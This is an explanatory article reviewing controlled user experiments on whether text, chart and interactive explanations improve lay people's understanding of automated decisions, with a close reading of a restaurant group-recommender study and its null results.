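# Do textual and multimodal explanations improve people's understanding of AI decisions? Controlled experiments and their null results

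## How an experiment tests whether an explanation helps

Banks, employers, public offices and web shops use automated systems to recommend, predict and decide. Designers often attach an explanation to the output, such as a sentence or chart that gives an account of why the system produced it. The field that develops these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, cites an estimate that only about a fifth of XAI evaluation projects involve people. But only experiments with people can show whether someone who gets an explanation understands the system better than someone who gets none.

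Suppose Ana applies online for a loan and the bank's software turns her down. She might get a letter that gives only the result, or one that also says the bank refused because she missed a payment in the past two years. The longer letter seems clearly better, because it lets her check whether she missed a payment, dispute the claim if she didn't, and work out what to fix before she applies again.

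Designers and lawmakers hope that explanations will help people understand AI decisions. In the United States, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule of the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, entitles applicants refused credit to the specific principal reasons. A lender may not simply answer that they failed to reach a qualifying score. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer refused a phone contract of €10 a month. It held that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, in the words of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The rules that classify these systems as high-risk apply from 2 December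 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Kinds of explanation

How much Ana can learn about a loan decision depends on what she gets to see. Suppose the lender's software gives an applicant one point for every full €500 of monthly income and subtracts two for every payment missed in the past two years. It approves anyone with five points or more. The form also asks how long the applicant has lived at her address, but the software ignores the answer. Ana earns €3,000 a month and missed one payment, so she gets six points minus two, or four, and the software refuses her.

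The letter with its sentence of reasons is the simplest explanation Ana could get. A feature importance explanation shows how much each input counted towards the output: plus six for Ana's income, minus two for the missed payment, zero for the address. Rong and colleagues found this type in more of their 97 studies than any other. A counterfactual explanation shows what change to the input would have led to a different output. Ana would read that she would have got the loan with no missed payment, or with an income of €3,500. The European judges had this form in mind when they suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

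Designers can also show any of this visually. A bar chart might show Ana's points for each input next to the pass mark. For systems that classify images, a heatmap colours the parts of the picture that counted most. Researchers call the form of an explanation its modality, and a multimodal explanation combines two or more forms, usually text with a chart or picture. The effect of modality is hard to isolate because a chart may contain figures that the text omits, in which case comparing the two varies the content along with the form. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained an Austrian algorithm for sorting job-seekers to 30 people through written comments, a conversation or an interactive display, with identical information in all three.

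Every explanation Ana has seen so far is local, meaning that it accounts for a single decision. A global explanation describes how the system works in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan application as an example of a local explanation. They suggest that local explanations suit people who need a justification for one decision, while a scientist or someone looking for bias may need a global one. The difference matters for any test of understanding, because Ana would have to work out missing information herself to predict what the software will do with somebody else's application. Her sentence of reasons doesn't mention income, the list of feature importances doesn't include the pass mark, and the counterfactual explanation gives her two ways to reach the pass mark but not the rule that sets it.

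### Testing understanding

Objective understanding is how well a person answers test questions about how a system behaves, scored against the system's real behaviour. Three types of question recur in the experiments. With the loan rule above, they would look like this:

| Type of question | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation question: what will the system output for a new case? | Ben earns €4,000 a month and missed two payments. Will the software approve or refuse him? | Refuse. Eight points minus four leaves four. |
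| Counterfactual question: which change to a case would change the output? | The software refused Ben. Which change would have got him the loan: two more years at his address, an income of €4,400, or one missed payment fewer? | One missed payment fewer, which gives him six points. At €4,400 he still has only four, and the address doesn't count. |
| Error-detection question: is the shown output the one the system would really give? | Carla earns €2,500 a month and missed no payment. The screen shows "refused". Is that correct? | No. Carla has five points, so the software would approve her. |

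From her one sentence Ana could guess right about Ben, but she would have no way of knowing that Carla's €2,500 is just enough.

A participant's prediction is correct if it matches the software's decision, even when that decision is wrong. If the software refuses Ben a loan, "refuse" is the right answer even though a human lender might consider him a good borrower. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of the simulation task requires people to reproduce the model's output "regardless of the true output". A poorly designed test can fail to measure whether people understand the model. If a system that recognises animals in photographs is nearly always right, a participant who has learned nothing about it can score well by naming the animal. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) therefore balanced its test cases by whether the model was right or wrong, so that participants could not score well just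 by knowing the true answer.

The question types also differ in difficulty for reasons that have little to do with explanations. Someone who guesses at random will get about half of yes-or-no questions right but only a quarter of those with four options. A counterfactual question can require working through the rule once for every option. Rong and colleagues list other tasks, such as identifying which inputs the system uses or predicting when it will be wrong. They call the last task failure prediction, and it is easy to confuse with error detection. Carla is asked whether the screen shows the software's real output, whereas in failure prediction she would be asked whether the real output is wrong.

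Self-reported understanding, also called subjective or perceived understanding, is how well a person says they understand the system, usually on a rating scale. In a typical item, participants rate how much they agree with the statement "I can predict how the model will behave". These ratings are easy to collect, and they matter because a customer who feels lost may give up on a complaint she could have won. But they are a poor substitute for a test because, as Rong and colleagues point out, people's ratings often don't match their test scores.

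Schmude and colleagues used a broader definition of understanding than the two measures cover together. It comes from research on learning, and it says that a person who understands something can explain it, interpret it, apply it, take a perspective on it, empathise with others' views of it and reflect on their own. They looked for these abilities in interviews. Such interviews can reveal half-formed or mistaken ideas that a multiple-choice test would miss, but 30 participants spread over three modalities are too few to show much about which modality works best.

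### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Many user studies of explanations measure something other than understanding. Rong and colleagues sort the outcomes into four groups: understanding, trust, usability (which includes satisfaction and mental effort), and the performance of people and AI working together. A gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the others, as the loan rule shows. A bank clerk who follows the software every time may have no idea how it works. A colleague who knows the rule by heart may trust it less, because it counts a forgotten phone bill as heavily as a missed mortgage payment. Ana may be satisfied with a courteous letter even though she learned nothing from it.

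Decision accuracy is a separate measure. If the clerk's task is to predict who will repay, and Ben would repay, then the accurate prediction is that he will, even though the software refuses him. An explanation could help the clerk overrule the software when it is wrong, or it could make a wrong refusal look convincing.

One experiment can measure several of these outcomes if it measures each separately. In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), each participant worked through 32 cases. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the machine's prediction with or without an explanation, and then made a final prediction. Comparing their first and final predictions shows how much the machine influenced them. Participants answered questions about understanding only afterwards, in an exit survey.

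### A typical online study

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish experiments inside a real application, such as doctors diagnosing patients, from experiments that give lay people a simplified task. Simplified experiments cost less and can recruit far more participants. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) used a nearly standard procedure to run a simplified experiment on software that picks a restaurant for a group of friends.

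Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered the study by posting their questions, variables and hypotheses on a public website, the Open Science Framework. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to search the data for any difference that looks good and then present it as the one they were looking for. They then recruited 290 adults with good English through Prolific, a company that keeps a panel of people willing to take part in studies, and paid them £9 an hour.

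The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three explanation conditions. The control group saw the software's choices without any explanation, a second group also saw a sentence of text, and a third group saw the same sentence with a bar chart. Some participants will be quicker with numbers than others, but random assignment tends to spread them across the groups, so a large difference in final scores is probably caused by the explanations. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of three rules the software could use to combine the friends' ratings. This made nine combinations with about 30 people in each, or roughly 90 people per explanation condition.

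Participants then worked through six training cases. In each, they looked at a table of ratings, chose a restaurant, saw the software's choice together with whatever explanation their group received, and chose again. The control group also watched the software make six choices, so they may have figured out part of its rule. The experiment therefore measures how much an explanation adds to that experience.

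After the training, participants rated two statements about their own understanding, answered six test questions (two of each type in the table above), and rated the statements again. The survey also contained two attention checks, items that anyone reading the questions will pass, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. Paid participants have a reason to hurry, and those who answer at random make any difference between the groups harder to detect. The researchers removed 19 people who failed the checks, leaving 271.

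If people who see explanations do better than a control group that doesn't, the cause might be the information in the text, or it might be that any extra text makes people slow down and look harder. Some researchers therefore add a group that gets a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no useful information.

Waterschoot and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each participant experiences only one condition. Slightly more than 55 per cent of the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed do the same. About 30 per cent use a within-subjects design, in which every participant goes through all the conditions, and the rest mix the two. Within-subjects designs need fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison. This helps when participants are scarce, and one study in the survey had only fourteen medical professionals. But in research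 on understanding, someone who has learned the loan rule from an explanation can't unlearn it before the round without one. Researchers can vary the order of the conditions so that this effect doesn't always favour the same one, but they can't remove it.

### Reading the results

Suppose the control group answers 70 per cent of the test questions correctly and the group with explanations answers 76 per cent. Two groups would seldom score exactly the same even if they had seen the same screens, so chance could account for some of the gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if explanations had no effect. A p-value of 0.20 means that, if explanations had no effect, chance would produce a gap of six points or more in one out of five such experiments. It does not mean there is a 20 per cent chance that the explanations are useless, because the calculation assumes that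 they are.

Researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, usually 0.05. Each additional test makes it more likely that at least one p-value will fall below the threshold by luck, so careful researchers lower the threshold. Waterschoot and colleagues tested two outcomes, so they halved theirs to 0.025.

With three or more groups, the usual method is analysis of variance, or ANOVA. It calculates F, the ratio of how far apart the group averages are to how much individuals differ within each group. If explanations do nothing, F tends to be around 1. With three groups and about 270 participants, F has to reach about 3 for p to drop to 0.05. A significant F shows that at least some of the groups differ, and researchers then compare them in pairs to find out which. When an experiment varies two things at once, ANOVA also tests for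 an interaction, which in the restaurant study would mean that explanations help more with one of the software's rules than with another.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will give a significant result if a real effect of a certain size exists. It rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect. Waterschoot and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 257 people for 85 per cent power to detect an effect size of 0.25, meaning that the group averages spread about a quarter as widely as individual scores within a group. A study of that size will often miss a weaker effect, so a null result (a difference between groups that is not statistically significant) does not by itself show that explanations made no difference. To support that conclusion, researchers need confidence intervals or an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller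 than a margin fixed in advance as too small to matter.

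## Earlier experiments on university admissions, reoffending and forest cover

Two early experiments did much to create the expectation that explanations improve understanding. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested explanations of software that decides on university admissions. Wang and Yin compared four kinds of explanation on two other tasks, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend and identifying the trees that cover a piece of land. Waterschoot and colleagues later reused types of test question from Wang and Yin in their restaurant study, and Kölmel, Becker and colleagues modelled the test questions in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026) on those of Cheng and colleagues.

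### University admissions

Cheng and colleagues invented 100 applicants to an American graduate school, using published statistics about real applicants to a public university. Each applicant had fifteen attributes, including test scores and grades. Two of the researchers sorted the applicants into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept, and the team trained a model on these decisions. The model gave each attribute a weight and added up the results, much as the lender's software adds up Ana's points, and the total determined the decision.

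The researchers then built four interfaces, each either white-box or black-box and either static or interactive. A white-box interface shows how the software computes its decision, in this case with a bar chart like the one that shows Ana's points next to the pass mark. A black-box interface shows only the applicant's details and the result. A static interface lets people scroll through a fixed set of cases. An interactive one would let Ana change her missed payments from one to zero and see the refusal change to an approval.

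The participants were 202 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Three failed an attention check, which left 199, or about 40 in each of five groups. Seven in ten said they had little or no knowledge of algorithms. Four groups each explored one interface for as long as they liked. The control group got a web page listing the attributes the software considers. Everyone earned $2 plus up to $3 more for correct answers.

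The test had twelve questions. Five were simulation questions, which asked how the software would classify an applicant or which of three applicants had the best chance. Four asked which change would help an applicant most, for example whether 15 more points would help more on the verbal or the quantitative part of the GRE entrance exam. These resemble counterfactual questions, except that the change doesn't have to alter the decision.

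The remaining three questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden. Participants can't use general knowledge to predict what happens when "Unnamed Attribute 1" rises from 40 to 70, so a right answer is better evidence that they learned it from the interface. When the attribute is named, as with grades, most people will say that better grades improve an applicant's chances even if they have learned nothing about the software.

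Participants reported their understanding by rating a single statement, "I understand the admission algorithm", from 1 to 7. The group averages below are calculated from the regression results that Cheng and colleagues published. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

| What the group saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-reported understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent |
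|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes (control) | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static black-box | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static white-box | 6.0* | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive black-box | 6.9* | 5.3* | 10.0* |
| Interactive white-box | 7.5* | 5.4* | 11.9* |

The control group's score of 4.6 is about what guessing would produce. The questions on hidden attributes had three possible answers, and the simulation questions had three or four. If the questions about changes had two, as in the published example, someone guessing would average a little over four. People therefore learned very little from the list of attributes, which left plenty of room for improvement. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong.

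Cheng and colleagues write that all four interfaces significantly raised test scores, but their figures support this for only three. The static black-box group, who scrolled through twenty applicants and the software's decisions, scored 0.55 of a question higher than the control group, who had seen no decisions. The standard error (the typical size of chance variation in such a gap) was 0.45, so this is a null result, meaning the static black-box group did not clearly do better.

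In later experiments, unlike this one, the control group usually sees the software's decisions, so the closest equivalent here is the static black-box group. The benefit of a white-box explanation is smaller when measured against that group. Cheng and colleagues report that white-box interfaces added 1.09 correct answers to a baseline of 4.88. That baseline is roughly halfway between the control group's 4.63 and the static black-box group's 5.18, and the numbers add up only if the researchers combined the two groups. Without the control group, the white-box advantage is about 0.8 of a question among the static interfaces and 0.6 among the interactive ones. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that neither gap is significant alone and that the two combined are only just significant.

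The evidence that interaction helps is stronger. Cheng and colleagues estimated the benefit at 2.06 questions. The same correction reduces it to between 1.5 and 1.8, still far more than chance would readily produce. Interaction also raised self-reported understanding, by 0.51 of a point in the published analysis and by a little under 0.4 when the control group is left out of the baseline.

The white-box groups scored higher on the test than the black-box groups, but the two rated their own understanding almost identically. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the bar chart showed people how complicated the model was and so led them to underestimate their understanding, or that the extra mental work reduced their confidence, but they didn't test either idea. Participants with more technical literacy rated their understanding higher but did not score higher, while those with a university degree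 got about one more question right. The researchers found no evidence that either characteristic changed how much an interface helped.

None of the interfaces changed participants' trust, even though three of them improved understanding. In their comments, some participants objected to a machine deciding on admissions at all, and showing them more clearly how it calculated its decisions would not answer that objection. Others distrusted the software because of the hidden attributes, and one complained that these "mystery variables" carried a lot of weight. All five groups encountered the hidden attributes, so they can't explain the differences in test scores, but they may have lowered trust in every group.

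### What interaction adds

The interactive groups scored higher, but Cheng and colleagues report that interaction also added 4.75 minutes to the total time spent using the interface and taking the test. Across all four interfaces, each extra minute over the control group went with roughly half an extra correct answer. For instance, the interactive black-box group got 2.3 more answers right than the control group and took 5.2 minutes longer, while the static white-box group got 1.3 more right and took 2.7 minutes longer. Interaction may work mainly by keeping people at the task for longer, but participants chose how long to stay, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from the effect of the interface.

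Kölmel and colleagues also point out that someone who can change an applicant's details sees a new decision after every change, and may get far more information than someone scrolling through a fixed set. The gain might come from the extra decisions rather than from being in control.

They tried to keep the information equal across groups in a laboratory experiment with 64 students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe. The students studied a model with inputs named A to E, of which only A, B and C affected the outcome. For half an hour, all the students could pick from ten data points and request counterfactual explanations, ten at a time, as often as they wanted. One group got explanations generated with fixed settings. For another, the software randomly varied the priority given to changing each input. The last group set those priorities with sliders and could exclude an input altogether.

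The students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, measured by data points selected and explanations requested, but they learned no more. They averaged 7.4 out of 10 on the test, compared with 7.7 for both the fixed-settings and random-variation groups. Students with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest, at 4.3 out of 7, and those with sliders rated theirs lowest, at 3.1, a significant difference. The students with sliders also reported more frustration. Many of them used the sliders to exclude inputs, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task.

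The slider experiment doesn't establish that the gains in the admissions experiment came only from extra information. With about 21 students per group, its results are compatible with anything from a loss of more than a point to a gain of more than half a point from having sliders. Students with fixed settings could still request one set of explanations after another, so their task was quite different from scrolling through twenty applicants. The sliders also controlled how the software generated explanations, whereas participants in the admissions study changed the applicants' details. For a closer test, researchers could let one person experiment freely with the admissions software and then show another person the same sequence of applicants and decisions.

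Other attempts to make explanations interactive have had mixed results. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2022 insurance study by Bove and colleagues in which an interactive display made people more satisfied but did not improve their objective understanding. That display was much less interactive than the admissions interface. It let people see the relevant inputs in ranked order. The admissions interface may therefore have succeeded because it let people try out a case and see the answer. Doing this repeatedly is practice for the skill that a simulation question tests.

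### Reoffending and forest cover

Participants in the admissions study only had to learn how the software worked. Wang and Yin had people make predictions with the software's help. In one experiment, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir.

After a background survey and a tutorial, participants worked through the 32 cases, making a prediction before and after they saw the model's. Wang and Yin included both cases where the model was confident and cases where it was not. They wanted to know whether explanations improve people's understanding of the model, help them recognise when it is uncertain, and help them trust it to the right degree. The exit survey tested objective understanding, asked participants to rate their own understanding, and invited comments. By then even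 the control group had seen 32 of the model's predictions, compared with six choices in the restaurant study.

The other four groups each saw one kind of explanation:

- Feature importance, in Wang and Yin's narrower use of the term, shows how much each input matters to the model overall. It might show that previous offences generally count for more than age.
- Feature contribution shows how far each input pushed a particular prediction one way or the other, like the plus six and minus two in Ana's case.
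- Nearest neighbours are similar cases from the data, shown with their outcomes.
- Counterfactuals are explanations like the one that told Ana she would have got the loan with an income of €3,500.

Feature importance is therefore the global explanation in the set, and the other three are local. Summarising their results in *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) report that local explanations improved objective understanding (how well people answered questions about the model), while global explanations improved self-reported understanding.

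This might happen because a ranking of inputs is short and stays the same from case to case, so it feels familiar after 32 cases even though it doesn't show how many previous offences it takes to change a prediction. Feature contributions differ with every case, which makes them harder to summarise, but each one is a worked example of how the model reaches a prediction. Someone who has seen 32 of these has more information to use when a test question presents a new defendant.

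The benefits also depended on the task. On forest cover, Wang and Yin found that many of the explanations achieved none of their three aims, so they did not measurably improve people's understanding compared with the control group. On reoffending, feature contribution achieved more of the aims than the other explanations. Even there, counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model to the right degree, although many researchers consider them close to how humans explain decisions to each other.

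### Prior knowledge of the subject

Wang and Yin link the difference between the tasks to what people already know. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of participants said they had more prior knowledge of reoffending than of forest cover. Most people have some idea why a long criminal record might predict another offence, so an explanation that mentions it fits something they already believe. Someone who doesn't know where spruces grow learns little from being told that a site's elevation counted towards a prediction of spruce, and would have to memorise that fact along with similar ones about every other input.

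If this is right, prior knowledge has two opposite effects on an experiment. It lets the control group answer some questions by common sense, which leaves less for an explanation to add, but it also makes the explanation easier to absorb. Explanations do better on the familiar task only if the second effect outweighs the first. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three attributes to limit the use of common sense, but their study covered only one topic, so it can't show whether familiarity helped people use the rest of the explanation.

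The forest experiment may also have missed effects because it was smaller. If participants had been spread evenly, each group would have had about 156 people in the reoffending experiment and 112 in the forest cover experiment. A simple comparison of two groups would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.32 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individuals vary) in the larger experiment and 0.37 in the smaller one. An effect between those sizes could easily show up in one experiment and not the other, but that range is narrow, so sample size alone is unlikely to explain a broad failure on forest cover.

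The more serious problem is that the two tasks differ in many ways besides familiarity, including their inputs, the patterns in the data and how hard the cases are. Random assignment does not remove these differences. Wang and Yin later ruled out one alternative explanation in *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, which covers three experiments and adds models of different complexity. Feature contribution again did best on the task people knew more about, even when the model was complex. But the article still compares only two kinds of task, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

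Papantonis and Belle object that one of these tasks was relatively easy for lay people and the other very hard. They argue that someone who knows nothing about a subject will follow the model blindly, and that few organisations would give such a person a decision aid. They looked for a task in between and asked 112 people to use eight facts about a person, such as education, occupation and weekly hours, to predict whether that person earned more than $100,000 a year. They chose a mix of cases that lay people find easy and cases they find hard. Explanations significantly improved both objective and self-reported understanding. The result fits the idea that some knowledge of a subject is enough for an explanation to work, but Papantonis and Belle did not test an unfamiliar task for comparison.

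*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) kept the type of task the same and varied how well people knew the material. Participants judged software that reads handwritten digits, either the familiar 0 to 9 or the digits of Kannada, a language of southern India. The explanations were similar examples from the data. When the software was right, participants rated its answer as more correct for familiar digits than for Kannada (4.8 against 4.26 on a five-point scale) and found the explanations more helpful (4.77 against 4.37).

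This comparison is cleaner than the one between defendants and forests, and it confirms that familiarity changes how people respond to explanations, but it is weaker evidence about understanding. People who can read a digit can tell whether the software read it correctly without knowing how the software works. The researchers suspect that participants may call an explanation helpful simply because they can see that the answer is right. Consistent with this, people who saw Kannada digits rated the explanations as less helpful when the software had made a mistake.

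Familiarity is also relative. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) describes pilot sessions in which people used software to guess occupations from short biographies and to predict whether defendants would break the law or the conditions of their release. Participants related better to the biographies and understood those explanations better, but struggled with a counterintuitive pattern in the defendant data. Predicting what defendants would do was therefore the harder task, yet Wang and Yin used a similar task as their familiar one. The 83 per cent in their pilot said only that they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover, so they may still have known little about reoffending.

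Perhaps the best evidence against a strong version of the prior-knowledge account comes from the students in Karlsruhe. The inputs were called A to E, so the students couldn't rely on common sense, yet they averaged between seven and eight points out of ten. People can evidently learn a simple model without knowing what it is about, at least if they have a technical education and half an hour to study it. Kölmel and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their experiment doesn't show how much the explanations helped. A direct test would use one model and one set of explanations, and show half the participants the real input names and the other half only letters, with a control group for each.

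## Restaurant recommendations for groups: no explanation, text, or text with a chart

The control group in the admissions experiment saw none of the software's decisions, so part of the other groups' advantage may have come from seeing examples rather than explanations. Waterschoot and colleagues avoided this problem in their restaurant study by showing all 271 participants tables of ratings and the restaurants that the software chose based on them. The explanation conditions differed only in whether the choice came with no explanation, a sentence, or a sentence and a bar chart. The researchers predicted that explanations would raise both objective and self-reported understanding, and that the version with a chart would raise them more, but the data supported neither prediction.

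### Three rules for merging ratings

A group recommender is software that suggests a film, a playlist, a trip or a restaurant to several people at once. It needs a rule for merging their tastes, and researchers have borrowed several from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. The restaurant study used three of them:

- The additive rule adds up everyone's ratings and picks the restaurant with the highest total.
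- Least misery looks only at the lowest rating each restaurant received, and picks the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest.
- Approval voting counts the ratings above a threshold, which in this study was 3 out of 5, and picks the restaurant with the most.

Suppose five friends have rated four restaurants from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

| | Pizzeria | Noodle bar | Bistro | Steakhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
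| Dana | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Emil | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Farah | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Gus | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Hugo | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total (additive) | 19 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Lowest rating (least misery) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ratings above 3 (approval voting) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The additive rule picks the pizzeria because its three top ratings outweigh Hugo's 1. Approval voting picks the noodle bar, which four of the five friends like, although nobody loves it. Least misery picks the bistro because nobody gave it a 1.

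Anyone can apply these rules by hand, and someone who knows which rule the software uses can predict its choice unless there is a tie. Each participant had only one short rule to learn, so the study is an unusually clean test of understanding. The software is also simpler than many real group recommenders, which may apply such a rule to ratings predicted by another model.

### One friend with different tastes

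Four members of Hugo's group have similar tastes, but Hugo does not share them. Waterschoot and colleagues call this a minority position, and they used only groups of this type. They reasoned that a choice for friends who all agree needs no explanation, but one that overrides one person could look unfair.

They created the groups with a program from an earlier study that some of them had worked on, *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation* (Barile, Draws and colleagues, 2023). The program drew random sets of ten ratings and kept only those that met two conditions. Any two of the four like-minded friends had to be more alike than about three quarters of random pairs. The fifth had to differ from each of the four more than about three quarters of random pairs differ from each other.

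In one of the minority groups that Barile and colleagues generated, the friends rate ten restaurants, and all three rules rank the same one first, a restaurant that nobody rated below 3. The friends don't want to go back too soon, so the software removes each restaurant they visit and recommends the next one in its ranking. By the fourth dinner, the three rules recommend three different restaurants. Pat, the friend in the minority, gave the lowest possible rating to the restaurants recommended by the additive rule and approval voting, and a 2 to the one recommended by least misery.

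Every scenario in the restaurant study was about a group's fourth dinner. Below the table of ratings, participants saw the three restaurants the group had already visited, in order, followed by the software's new choice. The researchers excluded cases in which two restaurants tied for fourth place, which would have had two defensible answers.

The earlier visits also followed the software's recommendations, so even the control group saw four of the software's choices in each case and 24 across the six training cases. A participant who noticed that the group had gone first to the restaurant with the highest total, then to the one with the next highest, could have worked out the additive rule without any explanation.

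### The explanations and the test

During training, the control group learned only which restaurant the software recommended. The text group also got a reason, worded differently for each rule. Under the additive rule, the reason was that the restaurant "achieves the highest total rating"; under approval voting, that it has the most ratings above 3; and under least misery, that nobody in the group "has a real problem with it".

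Some of these sentences are more informative than others. The ones for the additive rule and approval voting state the whole rule. The one for least misery doesn't mention ratings, and a reader who saw it next to the bistro might wonder why Hugo's rating of 2 doesn't count as a real problem. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Tintarev and colleagues, 2018) gives a more specific example for the same rule, which states the group's score for the item and names the member whose low rating determined it.

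The multimodal group saw the same sentence and a bar chart of every friend's rating for every restaurant. Restaurants the friends had already visited were grey, the remaining candidates were red, and the software's choice was yellow. A line on the chart marked each restaurant's score under the rule being used, which was its total, its lowest rating or its count of ratings above 3. For least misery, the chart therefore supplied the information missing from the sentence. Otherwise it mostly repeated the table, with the calculations done. No group saw the chart without the sentence, so the experiment can only show the chart's effect when added to the text.

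The test then presented new cases. If the software used the additive rule, a simulation question about Hugo and his friends would ask where it would send them, and an error-detection question might show the noodle bar and ask whether that is right. A counterfactual question takes more work. It might ask which of these changes would alter the choice:

- Gus lowers his rating of the pizzeria from 3 to 2.
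- Emil raises the bistro from 4 to 5.
- Dana raises the steakhouse from 2 to 5.
- Hugo raises the noodle bar from 1 to 4.

Only Hugo's change would put the noodle bar ahead of the pizzeria, by 20 points to 19. To be sure of that, a participant has to work out the new totals and compare them with the old ones.

Participants rated their own understanding before and after the test, but the researchers analysed only the later ratings. Finally, participants went back to the first training case and explained in their own words how the system had reached its recommendation. The researchers did not include these answers in either measure of understanding, although they might have been the most direct evidence of who could state the rule.

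### Results

Participants answered 72 per cent of the test questions correctly and rated their own understanding at 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The analysis of variance gave these results:

| What varied | Objective understanding | Self-reported understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (none, text, text with chart) | F = 1.49, p = 0.23 | F = 2.27, p = 0.10 |
| Merging rule | F = 4.08, p = 0.018 | F = 6.35, p = 0.002 |
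| Interaction of the two | F = 0.44, p = 0.78 | F = 0.25, p = 0.91 |

At a threshold of 0.025, the merging rule had a significant effect on both measures, but the explanations had no significant effect on either. The researchers also found no evidence that explanations helped more with one rule than with another. This is a little surprising, because the least misery sentence is much vaguer than the two that state their rule outright. If people had depended on the text to learn the rule, those two should have helped more.

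Waterschoot and colleagues also published the scores for each type of question. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Condition | Simulation | Counterfactual | Error detection | All six questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 52% | 82% | 69% |
| Text | 81% | 54% | 91% | 75% |
| Text with chart | 74% | 53% | 84% | 70% |

The text group did best on every type of question. Overall, it scored about six percentage points higher than the control group, or a little over a third of a question out of six. This difference could well be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

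The largest gap is in error detection, where the text group scored nine points higher than the control group. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.02 for this gap taken alone. But the table allows nine comparisons between pairs of groups, and picking out the most striking one calls for a lower significance threshold. A new experiment could reasonably test whether text explanations improve error detection.

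The chart group's scores make the text group's lead harder to interpret. The chart group read the same sentence, so if the sentence helped, they should have benefited too, yet they scored almost the same as the control group. The text group's lead may have been due to chance, or a busy chart with fifty ratings may have distracted people from a short sentence that contained all they needed. Self-reported understanding was also slightly higher with text alone than with the chart, but neither pattern is strong enough to show which possibility is right.

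Error detection looks much easier than simulation in the table, mostly because its questions were easier to guess. They had two possible answers, whereas the other types had four or more. If everyone who didn't know an answer picked one at random, the control group's scores of 82 per cent on error detection and 73 per cent on simulation both imply that roughly two thirds of its answers came from knowledge. The same calculation gives about 40 per cent for counterfactual questions, so these were harder than the other two types, which were about equally hard.

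The differences between merging rules all involved approval voting. Participants who saw least misery scored higher on the test than those who saw approval voting (p = 0.024, corrected for multiple comparisons), and those who saw the additive rule rated their own understanding higher than those who saw approval voting (p = 0.001). Approval voting may be hard to work out from examples because of its threshold: participants have to realise that a 4 and a 5 count the same and that a 3 doesn't count. But the text stated the threshold, and there was no sign that it helped more with approval voting than with the other rules.

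Some rules may also be easier to use. Under least misery, a participant can cross out every restaurant with a 1 as long as at least one restaurant has none, which may leave only a few to compare. The additive rule requires adding five numbers for each of the seven restaurants still available. A higher test score under least misery might therefore reflect less arithmetic rather than better understanding.

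Waterschoot and colleagues recommend that designers who care about understanding consider the additive rule or least misery instead of approval voting. They base this advice on comparisons they describe as exploratory, and they don't discuss a drawback of following it. The rules lead to different restaurants, so a designer who chooses a rule because it is easy to understand is also deciding how much weight Hugo's opinion gets.

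### Whether the task was too hard or too easy

Waterschoot and colleagues reject the possibilities that the task was so hard that people gave up or so easy that they didn't need help. Explanations couldn't have improved scores in either case.

The researchers argue that the task wasn't too hard, because scores were fairly high even in the control group and participants took longer than expected. People who had given up would have rushed and done badly. This is a good argument against widespread disengagement, but it is less convincing about difficulty, because conscientious people who are struggling also take a long time, and all three groups got nearly half of the counterfactual questions wrong.

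They argue that the task wasn't too easy because participants rated their own understanding lower after the test and nobody commented on a lack of difficulty. The lower ratings do suggest that the questions were harder than people had expected. But explanations would be redundant if people could easily learn the rule from the examples, and a hard test doesn't rule that out. Someone might have understood the additive rule by the third training case and still lost confidence when they had to recalculate four sets of totals.

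The counterfactual scores are better evidence that there was room for improvement. Judging from the control group's average and standard deviation, about two in five of its members got both counterfactual questions right and about a third got both wrong. Yet the three groups scored almost the same, at 52, 54 and 53 per cent.

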